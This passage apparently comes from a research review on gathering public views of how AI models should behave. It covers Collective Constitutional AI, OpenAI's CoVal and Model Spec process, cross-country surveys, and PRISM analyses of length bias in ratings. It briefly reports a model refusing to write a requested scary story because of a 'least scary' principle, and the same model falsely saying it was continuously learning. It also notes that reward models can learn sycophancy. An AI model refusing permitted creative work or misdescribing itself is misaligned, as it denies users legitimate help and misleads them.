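The researchers recruited 1,002 people who were representative of US adults by age, gender, income and region, but excluded anyone unfamiliar with generative AI because people in earlier trials had submitted confused or irrelevant statements. Participants used Polis, a website where people vote to agree with, disagree with or pass on one another's statements. They had to vote on some statements before adding their own, and the researchers supplied 21 as examples. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Moderators removed duplicates, nonsense and requests that training could not satisfy, which left 275 statements.

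Software sorted participants into two groups by how they voted. The researchers then scored each statement by multiplying the share of one group that agreed with it by the share of the other. If 95% of one group and 40% of the other agreed, the score would be 0.95 × 0.40, or 0.38, and the statement would be rejected because the cut-off was 0.723. If the first group contained two-thirds of the participants, the same statement would have the support of about 77% of all participants and would easily win an ordinary vote. The researchers chose the cut-off so that the public's constitution would contain 95 distinct ideas, the same number as Anthropic's.

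*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) criticises the process as a form of majority rule. The scoring prevents the larger group from outvoting the smaller one, but it doesn't protect minorities within the groups. A statement that 10% of each group objects to scores 0.81 and becomes a principle.

Merging similar statements left the researchers with 75 principles. About half of the ideas overlapped with those in Anthropic's principles. The public put more emphasis on objectivity, balanced information and accessibility for people with disabilities, and more often described what an AI should do than what it should avoid. Some statements received too little support, such as "AI should have emotion", "AI should not give advice" and "AI should be an ordained minister".

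*Collective Constitutional AI*, Anthropic's own account of the project, describes two statements that failed because the groups disagreed. One said that AI should put the common good above individual preferences, and the other said that it should put individual liberty above collective welfare. Both were among the researchers' 21 examples, so the votes show that people disagree about this question, but not that they would have raised it themselves.

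Huang and colleagues conclude that participants tended to agree about how chatbots should behave, but many of the principles are hard to oppose. One, which Klingefjord and colleagues cite as vague, asks for the response with "the most good qualities". They also point out that two people who agree with a statement may have different values in mind. However, they say the process identified a shared value that AI should not give advice, when that statement did not win enough support.

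Participants also did not say which principle should take priority when two conflict. For example, the full list in Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) includes one principle that favours the least harmful response and another that favours answering questions "without filter".

### What the public's principles did to the model

The researchers trained two small models that differed only in their constitutions. The models did equally well on tests of mathematics and general knowledge. The model trained on the public's principles showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test, including disability and physical appearance. Anthropic describes this difference as small, and as the only clear one in the test results.

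People who talked to both models noticed little difference. The largest gap was 22 points on a rating scale for harm, so one model would win about 53% of comparisons. The paper calls the scale "harmfulness" in one place and "harmlessness" in another, so it is unclear which model did better.

Individual answers differed more. When the two models were asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained why it wasn't, while the other responded that it had no view. The first answer fits the public's emphasis on facts.

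Other answers suggest that the model followed the wording of a principle but not its purpose. One principle favours the response that is "least scary". When a user asked for a very scary story about death, the public's model refused, while the other model wrote one. People who voted for this principle may have wanted an AI that doesn't threaten or alarm them, not one that refuses to write scary stories. Another principle favours responses that show learning from mistakes. When a user asked whether it could learn new things, the public's model replied that it was continuously learning and improving, and that its creators were constantly training it on new data. The other model answered that its knowledge didn't change with new experiences, which was probably closer to the truth.

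These are selected examples, and the researchers had no direct measure of how closely a model followed its constitution. They also used the same training requests for both models, which Anthropic thinks was probably a mistake because some of the public's principles had nothing to do with those requests. *C3AI* (2025) noted that researchers had yet to investigate how far such models follow specific principles. Someone who saw the refused ghost story might have reworded the principle, and Huang and colleagues suggest showing participants examples of a model's behaviour before they vote.

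### Are the reasons people give the real ones?

CoVal relies on people to explain, after ranking several answers, what made one better than another, but they may not know. People sometimes even justify choices they did not make. The prepared criteria could also suggest reasons participants had not considered when they ranked the answers. For example, the accountant might prefer a reply for its friendly tone, then see "compares living costs" on the list and rate that criterion +8 because it sounds sensible.

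The first CoVal study offers a partial test of whether the criteria describe people's reasons. If they do, they should fit the rankings that the same people had just made. Scores from the full version put only 61% of pairs in the same order as the crowd did, and scores from the core version 58%, compared with 50% for guessing. Hitzig and colleagues find this reassuring because it shows that the criteria contain some information about preferences, but the criteria also leave much of the ranking unexplained.

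The match was weaker than the 75% in the follow-up study. This is surprising because the original answers covered a wider range of scores, and CoVal generally predicts better when scores are further apart. The two studies used different answers, so the figures are hard to compare. The match may have been weaker because each original answer expressed a particular point of view. People may have ranked the answers partly by whether they agreed with them, but then written that an answer should be balanced and cite evidence.

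A weak match could mean that people misreported their reasons, but they may also have left some out, the grading may contain errors, or averaging may hide differences between people's reasons. Comparing each person's ratings with their own ranking would help separate these explanations.

Asking people sooner might also help. *Co-Constructing Alignment* (Arzberger, Liscio and colleagues, 2026) argues that values are often tacit, meaning they guide people's actions but are hard to put into words. Twelve researchers who used AI in their work kept diaries of moments when its response didn't fit the situation. They noted what they had wanted, what went wrong and what they did about it. In workshops two weeks after receiving the diaries, they discussed which values had been at risk, such as research integrity. Participants recorded events soon after they happened, but still worked out the values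 later and in a group. They described the problems more often as unexpected responses or failures at a task than as ethical violations.

Other researchers infer the criteria from the choices without asking anyone. In *CDRRM* (2026), a language model compares the chosen answer with the rejected one and writes the criteria that best explain the difference. The researchers then discard any criteria that fail to reproduce the choice. *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models* (Sodhi, Li and colleagues, 2026) starts from a trained reward model and produces a readable rubric that imitates it.

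Criteria found this way fit a person's choices but may not be the reasons for them. If the kinder reply is usually also the longer one, "be kind" and "be long" predict the same choices. Even an accurate rubric could include criteria that people would reject. Sodhi and colleagues note that reward models can learn sycophancy from human judgements, in which case the rubric should include "agree with the user". The accountant might be influenced by flattery but never name it as something she wants.

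To separate some of these possibilities, researchers could show the accountant two replies of the same length and tone, only one of which asks about her parents. If she and others like her consistently pick the reply that asks, the question probably matters to them, whatever they say about it. CoVal's follow-up study came close to this by rewriting existing answers to meet additional criteria. But each rewrite could add up to three criteria and might also have changed the length and tone, so the study can't show which change people responded to.

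## How far do groups differ, and how do people want disagreements settled?

An average can hide groups of people who want opposite things from AI. Researchers have compared AI developers with the public, one country with another, and men with women to see how well a person's group predicts what they want. A few have also asked who should decide when people disagree.

### AI practitioners and the public

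Jakesch, Buçinca and colleagues (2022), in *How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI*, surveyed three groups in the United States: a census-matched sample of 743 people, 755 crowdworkers, and 175 people who work on AI. Of these, 516, 607 and 140 respectively passed the attention checks and were kept. The study predates ChatGPT. Its scenarios involve AI that predicts disease for a clinic, assesses loan applicants for a bank, matches advertisements to viewers, or recommends films.

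Participants first chose the five most important values from a list of 12, which came mostly from published guidelines on AI ethics. In the public sample, 76% chose safety, and more than 60% chose each of performance, privacy and accountability. Someone choosing at random would pick each value 42% of the time. Crowdworkers' choices were similar to the public's. Practitioners chose fairness, inclusiveness, dignity and solidarity more often than the public did, but chose safety and performance less often.

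Participants then rated the importance of seven of the values in particular scenarios. The table shows how practitioners' ratings differed from the public's, and how ratings for the film recommender differed from those for the bank, after accounting for people's backgrounds. The scale appears to run from 0 to 1, so one step on the original five-point scale would be 0.25. An asterisk marks differences that could easily be due to chance.

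| Value | Practitioners compared with public | Film recommender compared with bank | Variation explained by all factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accountability | −0.10 | −0.18 | 13% |
| Transparency | −0.09 | −0.16 | 11% |
| Privacy | −0.08 | −0.08 | 8% |
| Safety | −0.06 | −0.09 | 8% |
| Fairness | −0.06 | −0.18 | 12% |
| Performance | −0.05* | −0.12 | 15% |
| Autonomy | about 0* | −0.04* | 7% |

Practitioners were more likely than the public to choose fairness as one of their five values, yet they rated it slightly lower. Both can be true because only the choice requires comparing values with each other. Someone who rates every value a little lower than the public does can still put fairness first.

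The gaps between practitioners and the public were less than half a step on the scale. For most values, the AI's purpose affected ratings more than whether the person worked in AI. The scenario, the sample and people's backgrounds together explained at most 15% of the variation in ratings, so people in the same group often rated the same kind of system differently. Some of this variation is probably noise, since each person rated each value only once.

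All three groups also put privacy ahead of performance, and safety ahead of autonomy. They disagreed most about whether fairness should come ahead of performance. The public was almost evenly split, while practitioners leaned towards fairness. This difference was no longer statistically clear after the researchers accounted for politics and other characteristics. About 52% of practitioners described themselves as liberal, compared with 26% of the public, and Jakesch and colleagues estimate that this political difference explains about 27% of the gap in the two groups' views on fairness. People who had experienced discrimination were no more likely than others to put fairness ahead of performance.

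The practitioners may not be typical of their profession, because 156 of the 175 answered an open call on Twitter. *From Values to Frameworks* (2026) follows up with interviews about how people who build AI agents reason through such conflicts. It doesn't repeat the survey, so it can't show whether the gap has changed since 2022.

### Do people in different countries want different answers?

The best-known evidence that moral preferences about AI differ between countries comes from the Moral Machine, an online game in which players chose whom a self-driving car should spare when it was about to crash. In 2018, Awad and colleagues used millions of players' choices to sort countries into Western, Eastern and Southern clusters. Jakesch and colleagues note that the differences between countries correlated with their institutions and cultural traits.

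However, anyone could play, so the players were people with internet access who found the game and wanted to try it. They may have differed from other people in their country, more so in some countries than in others. The clusters are also based on country averages, which don't show how much people within a country disagree.

For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), YouGov recruited nationally representative samples of 3,000 adults in each of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday requests from a set of 60, such as for productivity tips or for help talking to one's mother, and chose the best of four chatbot answers to each.

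Most of the requests tested one of two dimensions from the World Values Survey, a long-running international study. The first contrasts traditional values, such as religion and respect for authority, with secular-rational ones, such as reason and individual choice. The second contrasts survival values, such as economic and physical security, with self-expression values, such as autonomy and diversity. Each of these requests had four answers: one for each end of the dimension, a balanced one, and the default answer of the language model Llama-3.3-70B. To a grieving person, for example, a traditional answer might appeal to faith, while a secular one might say that healing takes time.

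The researchers scored each choice as 0, 0.5 or 1 and averaged each person's scores. The results were similar in all five countries. Most people scored near the middle, but every country had people in all four combinations of the two dimensions. The dimensions did not explain differences between countries, although they do in the World Values Survey. Zhang and colleagues suspect this is because they used everyday requests, such as asking for productivity tips, whereas the World Values Survey covers subjects such as God, abortion and national pride.

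The study probably overstates how much people within each country differ. Its main analysis excluded every choice of the default answer, and Americans chose that answer 61% of the time. About 70% of the requests tested the two dimensions, so the average American had only five or six scored choices, or about three per dimension. Over three choices, someone picking at random among the other answers would score away from the middle 74% of the time, so some of the spread within countries must be chance.

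Countries did differ in how often people chose the default answer:

- United States: 61%
- Italy: 53%
- France: 51%
- Brazil: 45%
- India: 35%

Llama's default answers usually leaned towards secular-rational or self-expression values, and people in India may have chosen them less often because they wanted something more traditional. But Llama wrote the answers in English and translators put them into the other languages, so people may also have found them less natural.

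Zhang and colleagues also found that developers can miss differences between people by offering them answers that are too similar. The English answers of 21 language models, all from 2025 or earlier, leaned almost entirely towards secular-rational and self-expression values. When a model wrote four separate answers to a request, on average only 15% of the sets contained a traditional answer and 30% a survival one. When the researchers asked a model to write all four answers together and make them represent diverse values, the figures rose to 60% and 53%. People who want a traditional answer can't show that preference if they aren't offered one, so some earlier datasets may make groups look more alike than they are.

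The researchers used this method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the same five countries. The annotators came from a data-labelling platform, so they are less representative than the 15,000 people in the survey, who were a separate group. But the typical annotator made 67 comparisons, and at least ten people judged answers to each of 2,582 requests, so other researchers can use the dataset to measure individual differences more reliably and to see how often people disagree about the same request.

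### Gender, education and region in PRISM

Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale tested whether PRISM participants' backgrounds predicted what they wrote about how an AI should behave. The table shows the main differences, in percentage points, after accounting for other characteristics.

| Group | More likely to request | Less likely to request |
|---|---|---|
| Men | | helpfulness and kindness (−12.5), politeness (−5.6), creativity (−4.1) |
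| People with a graduate or professional degree | prudence (+11.9), truthfulness (+10.7), diversity of viewpoints (+6.8) | politeness (−11.2), helpfulness and kindness (−8.8) |
| Latin America | | truthfulness (−13.3) |
| Germanic Europe | prudence (+21.4) | |
| Nordic countries | customisation (+19.2) | |
| Central and Eastern Europe | customisation (+8.7) | |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | | diversity of viewpoints (−8.0) |

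Some of these gaps are large. For example, men and others differed by 12.5 points in how often they requested helpfulness and kindness, which only 23% of all participants requested. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale connect this gap to research suggesting that society teaches men to use communication more for practical ends and women more for relationships.

The analysis was exploratory, however, and some of the differences may be accidental. The researchers had no hypotheses in advance and examined ten characteristics and 13 values. In 130 independent tests, about six or seven results would pass the usual 5% threshold even if no characteristic mattered. The researchers also used the same data to decide which categories to combine and to test the result, which tends to make findings look more certain than they are. The differences in men's requests for kindness and Germanic Europeans' requests for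 prudence are among the strongest, but even the second could plausibly be from 11 to 32 points.

When the researchers counted mixed feelings as criticism, they found that men were more likely to be critical of guardrails, but the difference was not statistically significant when they left out people with mixed feelings.

The regional differences are also hard to interpret. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale suggest that German scepticism about machines might explain the requests for prudence, but they have no explanation for the other regional results. The sample covers only one country in Africa and two in South America. People in Latin America may also have mentioned truthfulness less often because they took it for granted. The researchers warn that such differences might not appear if someone asked people about each value directly.

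### A different value or a different meaning?

Two groups can also appear to disagree because they understand a word differently. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one person may take to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third actionable. Annotators asked to choose the more helpful answer may therefore choose different ones, even if they would want the same answer for themselves.

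Suppose two groups judge the chatbot's replies to the accountant, who is choosing between two jobs. One reply compares the salaries, and the other asks about her parents. In the first group, 70% say the salary reply is more helpful, compared with 40% in the second. Researchers could then ask everyone which reply is more informative, which is more supportive, and which they would want if they were her.

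If nearly everyone agrees that the salary reply is more informative and the other more supportive, the groups see the same qualities in the replies. If both groups are also equally likely to want the salary reply for themselves, the original gap probably came from different understandings of the word "helpful". But if the first group still wants the salary reply more often, the groups have different preferences. Researchers would need to ask why before calling this a difference in values, because one group might have less money.

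Psychologists test for this problem with a statistical method called differential item functioning. They compare people from different groups who score similarly on a set of questions about the same quality, and check whether the groups still answer one of the questions differently. If so, the groups may understand that question differently. The test needs several questions about each quality, so it can't be used on a dataset that records only which answer people preferred.

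Asking the same person twice doesn't show whether they understood the question as the researchers intended. Someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will answer consistently even if the researchers meant something else. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that the right response to a disagreement depends on its cause. If people want different things, an AI could adapt to each of them, but if they understood the question differently, researchers should rewrite it.

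Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale cite another study in which people in Nigeria, Germany and Japan discussed AI in education. All three groups wanted it to be accessible, but the Nigerian participants took this to mean good-quality output, and the German and Japanese participants adapting to the student. A survey that only measured whether people thought accessibility was important would have missed this difference.

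Jakesch and colleagues tried to avoid such misunderstandings by defining each value and testing the definitions in four pilot studies. For example, they replaced "non-maleficence" with "safety" because people did not understand the first term. But when participants chose their top five values, they saw a definition only if they moved the cursor over the word. The definition of fairness can also be read in different ways. Under it, a fair system treats all people equally, works equally well for everyone and does not reinforce biases or stereotypes. For a bank's loan system, treating groups equally could mean making equally accurate predictions about each group or approving the same share of each. Some of the gap between practitioners and the public may come from differences in how they understood the values.

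### Who should decide?

Before ChatGPT's release, researchers surveyed 1,000 Americans about how to choose the instructions for a powerful future AI. They described three kinds of AI: a personal assistant, a government adviser and a robot employee. Participants considered five ways of setting its instructions:

- The company that made the AI decides.
- The AI asks a wide range of people what they prefer.
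- The values of the AI's users decide.
- The AI does what it believes its users would do if they had a very long time to think.
- The AI considers many possible outcomes and chooses the one it believes is best for society.

The last option was generally the most popular, and it did well for all three kinds of AI. Letting the company decide was the least popular, and it did especially badly when people were asked how much they would trust an AI designed that way, rather than how an AI should be designed. Anthropic's 2025 survey of Americans also found little trust in AI companies, which suggests that this distrust has lasted.

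Following users' values was popular for the assistant and the robot but not for the government adviser. This makes sense if people are happy to let others make their own decisions but not to let one official's values shape the law. The accountant's chatbot could put family first because she does, but other people would have to live with a tax policy that followed her priorities.

The support for letting the AI find the best outcome for society is harder to interpret, because people can mean different things by "best". Supporters and opponents of legal abortion could both choose this option because each expects a wise AI to agree with them. The researchers make a similar point about religion, that people of different denominations might all be happy for God to settle a moral dispute because each expects God to be on their side. The researchers see this as a reason to hope that opponents could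 accept a shared procedure. But people might withdraw their support once the procedure produced an answer they disliked. Researchers could test this by showing participants such an answer and asking whether they would still accept it.

The descriptions may also have made the option more attractive. Participants had to imagine an AI that understood people very well and followed the intent of its instructions. A participant could trust that AI to decide what is best for society without trusting any existing AI to do so.

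### How OpenAI handled disagreement

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes how the company combined public opinion with its own judgement. OpenAI compared participants' rankings of answers in the first CoVal study with those of GPT-5 Thinking, which ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec. The participants didn't read the Spec.

People agreed with the model about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on principles about expressing uncertainty, not overstepping, fairness and objectivity. Most disagreements were about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

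The 80% figure depends partly on how GPT-5 Thinking interpreted the Spec. OpenAI acknowledges that the model's earlier training on human preferences probably influenced its rankings, so it may have agreed with people for reasons unrelated to the Spec. The results are also weak evidence about differences between countries, because all participants could read English, about a third lived in the United States, and OpenAI reported agreement for the participants as a group.

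OpenAI used two methods to turn disagreements into proposed changes. In one, an AI model looked for patterns, suggested new wording and checked whether the wording brought the rankings closer together. In the other, a researcher read people's responses and wrote proposals. The researcher inferred from one conversation that participants would want an AI to notice indirect signs of suicidal intent, a preference that the automated method missed.

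Staff then reviewed the proposals, adopting some for the next version of the Spec, postponing others, and rejecting the rest on principle or because they weren't feasible. The proposals ranged from clarifying a principle's wording to changing the principle itself. OpenAI was less willing to change the Spec's higher-priority rules.

OpenAI had some reason not to follow the participants automatically, because they judged each request separately. They did not have to consider whether a rule that seemed harmless in one conversation could allow large-scale political manipulation, or how permitting erotica might affect children. But OpenAI did not ask participants about the final proposals, so it doesn't know whether these concerns would have changed their minds. The process focused on preferences that participants shared, so it could identify where the Spec conflicted with a common view, but it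 did not settle disagreements between participants. OpenAI says future work could produce several sets of defaults for people with different values.

Jakesch and colleagues argue that public agreement isn't enough to justify a decision about AI, but that developers who reject a widely held preference could be required to explain why.

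## Do people rate AI answers by the qualities they say matter?

Someone who says accuracy matters most to them in a chatbot should reward accurate answers more than someone who cares mainly about creativity. Researchers can check this with PRISM, because its participants said which qualities mattered to them before they rated any answers. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) compared the stated priorities of 1,396 participants with their ratings of 29,347 answers, and found that how well the two match depends largely on how researchers measure the qualities.

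### What participants said was important

In the survey, participants moved sliders, scored from 0 to 100, to show how much they agreed with statements such as "It is important that an AI language model produces factual and informative responses."

Average ratings were between 86 and 90 for helpfulness, factuality and good writing, and 80.5 for safety. Participants agreed much less about whether an AI should reflect their own values or cultural perspective. Kirk and colleagues found that these ratings spread widely above and below an average of 54. A low rating doesn't necessarily mean that someone wants an AI without values, since a person who wants neutral answers about politics might also give one.

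Helpfulness ratings are of little use for telling people apart when almost everyone gives about 90. Chen and colleagues therefore calculated how important each quality was to a person relative to the other six. They subtracted the person's average rating from each of her ratings, then divided by the standard deviation, which measures how spread out her ratings are. If the accountant's seven ratings average 80 with a standard deviation of 10, a 95 for factuality becomes +1.5. The researchers left 33 people out of this part of the analysis because those people had rated all seven qualities the same.

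### What the ratings rewarded

People's ratings of the competing answers to their opening message differed considerably, with a median gap of 52 points between the best and the worst. Chen and colleagues compared answers only within a conversation, so a generous rater or an easy question could not distort the results. They used this regression:

rating = α + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + β₁₂x₁₂ + μ + π + ε

- α is the general level of the ratings in that conversation.
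- x₁ to x₁₂ are 12 features that a program can calculate from an answer's text, such as its length.
- β₁ to β₁₂ are the weights, or how many rating points go with each feature.
- μ is the effect of which model wrote the answer, and π is the effect of its position on the screen.
- ε is whatever the other terms leave unexplained.

The features are measured in standard deviations, so the weight on length is the expected difference in rating between two answers that differ by one standard deviation in length and are otherwise alike. Suppose one reply to the accountant is one standard deviation longer than another and has one standard deviation more refusal language. The regression predicts that she will rate it 5.56 − 2.14, or about 3.4 points, higher.

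The researchers designed seven of the features to match the qualities in the survey. The other five describe things the survey didn't ask about.

| Feature of the text | Quality it stands for | Mean stated importance | Rating points per standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity in meaning to the user's message | helpfulness | 89.6 | +3.69 |
| Numbers and capitalised words per 100 words | factuality | 88.7 | −0.51 |
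| No cut-offs, invented dialogue or repetition | good writing | 86.8 | +1.58 |
| Cautionary wording | safety | 80.5 | +0.05 |
| Phrases that introduce other viewpoints | diversity of viewpoints | 76.0 | +0.65 |
| Varied vocabulary | creativity | 69.8 | −0.07 |
| Similarity to the person's description of herself | personal values | 54.2 | +0.83 |
| Length | not in survey | – | +5.56 |
| Lists and headings | not in survey | – | +1.93 |
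| Positive tone | not in survey | – | +0.19 |
| Praise or validation of the user | not in survey | – | +0.09 |
| Refusals and "as an AI" disclaimers | not in survey | – | −2.14 |

Length had the largest weight, although nobody had asked participants whether they cared about it. Participants had given safety an average score of 80.5, but cautionary wording made almost no difference to their ratings.

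The table doesn't show that people who say they want safety and facts really want long answers with bullet points, partly because the text features are crude. To measure safety, the program looked for cautionary wording such as "consult a" and "harmful", but a recipe can be safe without such wording. The factuality measure counted numbers and names whether or not they were correct, so an answer that cites an invented book by a real author would score higher than the answer "I don't know of any."

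Longer answers may also have been better. PRISM's answers were short, with a median of 57 words, so a few more sentences could easily add something useful. About 13% of the answers reached a length limit and stopped mid-sentence. The preference for length persisted in later turns, where participants compared two answers from the same model, but it fell to 1.84 points.

The 12 features also leave most of the variation in ratings within conversations unexplained. The model that wrote an answer and the answer's position on the screen account for 19.5% of this variation, and adding all 12 features raises the figure to 25.6%. Some of the rest may reflect qualities the researchers didn't measure, such as whether the answer was right, and some may be inconsistency, since people sometimes rate the same answer differently a second time.

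### Length and formatting in newer comparisons

The models in PRISM date from 2023 or earlier and include GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2. Newer models write much longer answers, so people's preference for longer answers might have disappeared or reversed.

Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analysed about 137,000 votes covering 116 models from Compar:IA, a French government website where people compare answers from two anonymous models. After accounting for which models wrote the answers and for other features of the text, a one-standard-deviation difference in length raised the longer answer's odds of winning by 8.3%. If the two answers were otherwise equal, this would raise the longer one's chance of winning from 50% to 52%. Bold text raised the odds by 11.0%, while lists had no clear effect of their own.

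Varied vocabulary raised the odds by 16.8%, more than length or bold text did, but it made no difference in PRISM. It's hard to say why the results differ, because the two studies measured vocabulary differently and also differ in language, models and length of answers. The difference still suggests that the weights in PRISM don't describe what people like in every setting.

People also tended to prefer longer reports in *DSArena* (2026), where they compared reports by AI agents that had analysed data. They chose the report with more pages in 68.9% of comparisons, while AI models acting as judges did so in 57.6%. People chose the faster analysis in only 37.4% of comparisons, so the longer reports may often have contained more work.

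None of these studies shows how much of the preference for length and formatting is a bias. Zilinskas and colleagues tried to find out by removing the effects of style from the ranking of 116 models, which moved 36 of them by at least ten places. If style had been misleading voters, the new ranking should have agreed better with independent tests of what the models can do, but the researchers found no evidence of closer agreement. A clear layout can make an answer more useful, so adjusting for style may also remove real differences in quality.

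### Stated priorities and three measures of quality

The weights so far are averages for everyone. To test whether stated priorities matter, Chen and colleagues let the weight on each quality vary with how important a person had said it was:

weight = β + γS

S is the quality's relative importance to that person, such as the accountant's +1.5 for factuality. If γ is above zero, people who say a quality is important reward it more. If γ is zero, their stated priorities don't predict what they reward. The researchers averaged γ over the seven qualities, using three measures of quality.

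The simplest measure is the single text feature in the table above, such as cautionary wording for safety.

The next one combines all 12 features. At the end of each conversation, participants rated how well their favourite first answer performed on each quality. The researchers gave more weight to the features that best predicted these ratings. For example, if people tended to find longer answers more informative, length would count towards factuality.

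The last measure is a model's reputation, which is the average rating other participants gave it on the quality. The researchers calculated reputations from half the participants and tested them on the other half. They also corrected for the possibility that people who care about a quality perceive more of it.

| Measure of quality | What it describes | Average γ, tested separately | Average γ, tested together |
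|---|---|---|---|
| One text feature | the answer | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| Combination of 12 features | the answer | 0.42 | 0.33 |
| Reputation among other participants | the model that wrote it | 0.93 | 0.85 |

People's stated priorities made no detectable difference to how their ratings related to features of the text, but did affect how their ratings related to a model's reputation among other people. Those who gave factuality a high priority gave relatively higher ratings to models that other people had found factual, even though they couldn't see the models' names or the other people's ratings.

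The effect is small. Suppose two people differ by two standard deviations in how important they say a quality is, and one model's reputation for that quality is one standard deviation better than another's. The expected gap between the two models' ratings is then 2 × 0.85, or 1.7 points, larger for the person who cares more about the quality. The estimate is also imprecise. Repeating the whole analysis on random resamples of the participants gave a 95% interval of 0.15 to 1.13 for the 0.85 figure.

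Models that people found factual were usually also the ones they found helpful and well written. The average correlation between the seven reputations was 0.92, so reputation might just measure which models are good. Chen and colleagues checked this by pairing priorities with the wrong reputations, for instance the importance of safety with a model's reputation for creativity. The average γ fell to −0.06. When they removed each model's overall reputation and kept only its particular strengths, the average was 0.29, which is smaller but still clearly above zero. Stated priorities therefore seem to give some indication of which qualities a person rewards.

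The link was strongest for helpfulness (1.50) and good writing (1.43) and weakest for personal values (0.17). The low figure for values is unsurprising, because a model that reflects other people's values may not reflect the accountant's.

### Why the measure makes such a difference

Most of the text features don't capture what people perceive. The density of numbers and names had almost no relationship with how factual people thought an answer was (0.01, where 1 would be a perfect match). Length had a stronger but still weak relationship (0.09). Similarly, lists and headings predicted perceived helpfulness better than the feature designed to measure it.

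This suggests that people may rate longer answers higher because they care about factuality. Someone who can't easily check the facts in a 57-word answer about an unfamiliar subject may assume that the longer of two answers is better informed. A reward model trained on such ratings could still learn to score answers by length instead of accuracy.

However, the three measures differ in more than how closely they match people's perceptions. A reputation averages many people's opinions of many answers, which cancels out a lot of random error, while a text feature describes a single answer. Participants also rated performance only for their favourite answers, so a model's reputation leaves out the answers they disliked. The combination of features describes single answers but is meant to capture perceptions, so it might have helped to separate these explanations. But it predicted perceptions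 poorly, and its result was not clearly different from either of the others.

### Requests for shorter or longer answers

PRISM's survey had no slider for length, but several participants asked for short or concise answers when invited to name other important qualities. Participants could also comment on length in the written feedback at the end of each conversation.

Chen and colleagues searched this feedback and found requests for shorter answers from 7% of participants and for longer or more detailed answers from 24%. When an independent coder checked a sample, about three-quarters of the detected requests were genuine, but the search had found only around a fifth of all requests. It often missed indirect ones, such as a wish for more examples.

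Even with this imperfect measure, people who asked for shorter answers in their other conversations gave length less weight in their ratings, and those who asked for longer answers gave it more. For someone who asked for shorter answers in all their other conversations, the estimated weight is 6.16 points lower, about enough to cancel the average weight of 5.56. Few people did that, so this estimate is an extrapolation.

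The result held when the researchers used only feedback from earlier conversations, although the estimate fell to −3.50. It therefore can't be due only to people describing ratings they had already given. Within the same conversation, people's requests didn't match the weight they gave length in their ratings, perhaps because the feedback also covered the later turns.

The relative importance people gave the seven qualities did not predict how much they favored longer answers. To decide how long the accountant's answers should be, a developer would probably learn more by asking her about length than by asking how much she values helpfulness.

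### Predicting a person's next choice

Chen and colleagues also tested whether information about a person helps predict which of two answers they will rate higher. A model given no information about the person was right for 65.8% of pairs. The table shows how much different kinds of information changed this figure.

| Change to the model | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Add requests about length and formatting | +0.13 |
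| Add which models the person had favoured | +0.13 |
| Add importance ratings, using reputations | +0.02 |
| Add importance ratings, using text features | −0.23 |
| Add demographics and experience with AI | −0.55 |
| Use a better prediction method, with no personal information | +1.11 |

The largest gain from personal information was 0.13 percentage points, or about one more correct prediction in every 770 pairs. The researchers tried a dozen comparisons, so even that gain could be due to chance. Adding information can reduce accuracy because the model learns patterns that don't hold for new people.

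Chen and colleagues estimated that people still differ consistently in how much they reward length. If these differences follow a bell curve, the estimates imply that about 9% of participants prefer the shorter answer when other things are equal. It is hard to identify these participants because the median participant had only six conversations. The weights estimated from half of a person's conversations had almost no correlation (0.02) with those from the other half. When Chen and colleagues simulated participants whose preferences did differ by the estimated amounts, the correlations were still below 0.05. Six conversations are therefore too few to reveal an individual's preferences, even if those preferences are stable. They also cite *PRISM-X* (2026), a follow-up with 530 of the participants, which found only marginal gains from training on a person's own ratings.

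### Readers' tastes and the texts they chose

*LiteraryTaste* (Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2025) collected far more choices per person. Sixty readers answered questions about their reading habits, favourite genres and reasons for reading. They also rated the importance of 12 qualities, such as rich characters, an original style and a gripping plot. Each reader then chose the passage they preferred from each of 100 pairs. The passages were about 150 words long and came mostly from novels, poems and online stories, with some written by AI.

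The readers' tastes differed widely. Three people judged each pair, and they agreed only slightly more often than expected by chance (a kappa of 0.14). The researchers then tried to predict individual choices, which random guessing would get right 50% of the time.

| Information about the reader | Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Survey answers and demographics | chatbot | 61.4% |
| Survey answers and demographics | statistical model trained on all readers' choices | 62.4% |
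| 90 of the reader's own choices | simple statistical model | 62.4% |
| 90 of the reader's own choices | language model trained for that reader | 75.7% |

Chung and colleagues conclude that readers' stated tastes are of limited use for predicting their choices. They suggest that the survey may have missed important aspects of taste, that 60 readers may be too few, or that what people say they like may conflict with what they choose.

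The gap between 62.4% and 75.7% is probably overstated. The researchers saved ten versions of each reader's language model during training and reported the score of whichever did best on the test, which had only ten choices. If the ten versions had guessed independently at random, the best would have been right about 74% of the time on average. Luck must have contributed less than that because the versions were successive stages of the same model, but 75.7% is still too high. The simple model didn't have this advantage, and with 90 of a reader's choices it did no better than the best method did with the reader's survey answers.

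The 62.4% for survey answers may also overstate how well those answers predict a reader's choices, because that model could also learn what most readers like. A chatbot with no information about the readers predicted the majority's choice about as well as the best trained model did, at around 68%.

The passages may also have been too short for some of the stated tastes to matter. A reader who considers a gripping plot very important can't find much of one in 150 words. Tastes that a short passage can satisfy sometimes matched readers' choices. For example, all nine readers in one group said they enjoyed crime, mystery or thrillers, and they tended to choose suspenseful passages.

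### Which explanation fits best?

Poor self-knowledge is the most familiar explanation for a gap between the qualities people say matter and the ones they reward. In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often can't observe the causes of their own judgements and give plausible reasons instead. Some of PRISM's results fit this argument. When participants explained why they chose an answer, their reasons closely matched their ratings of its performance but were only weakly related to its length or other measured features. Someone might say she chose an answer because it was informative, without realising that its length made it seem informative.

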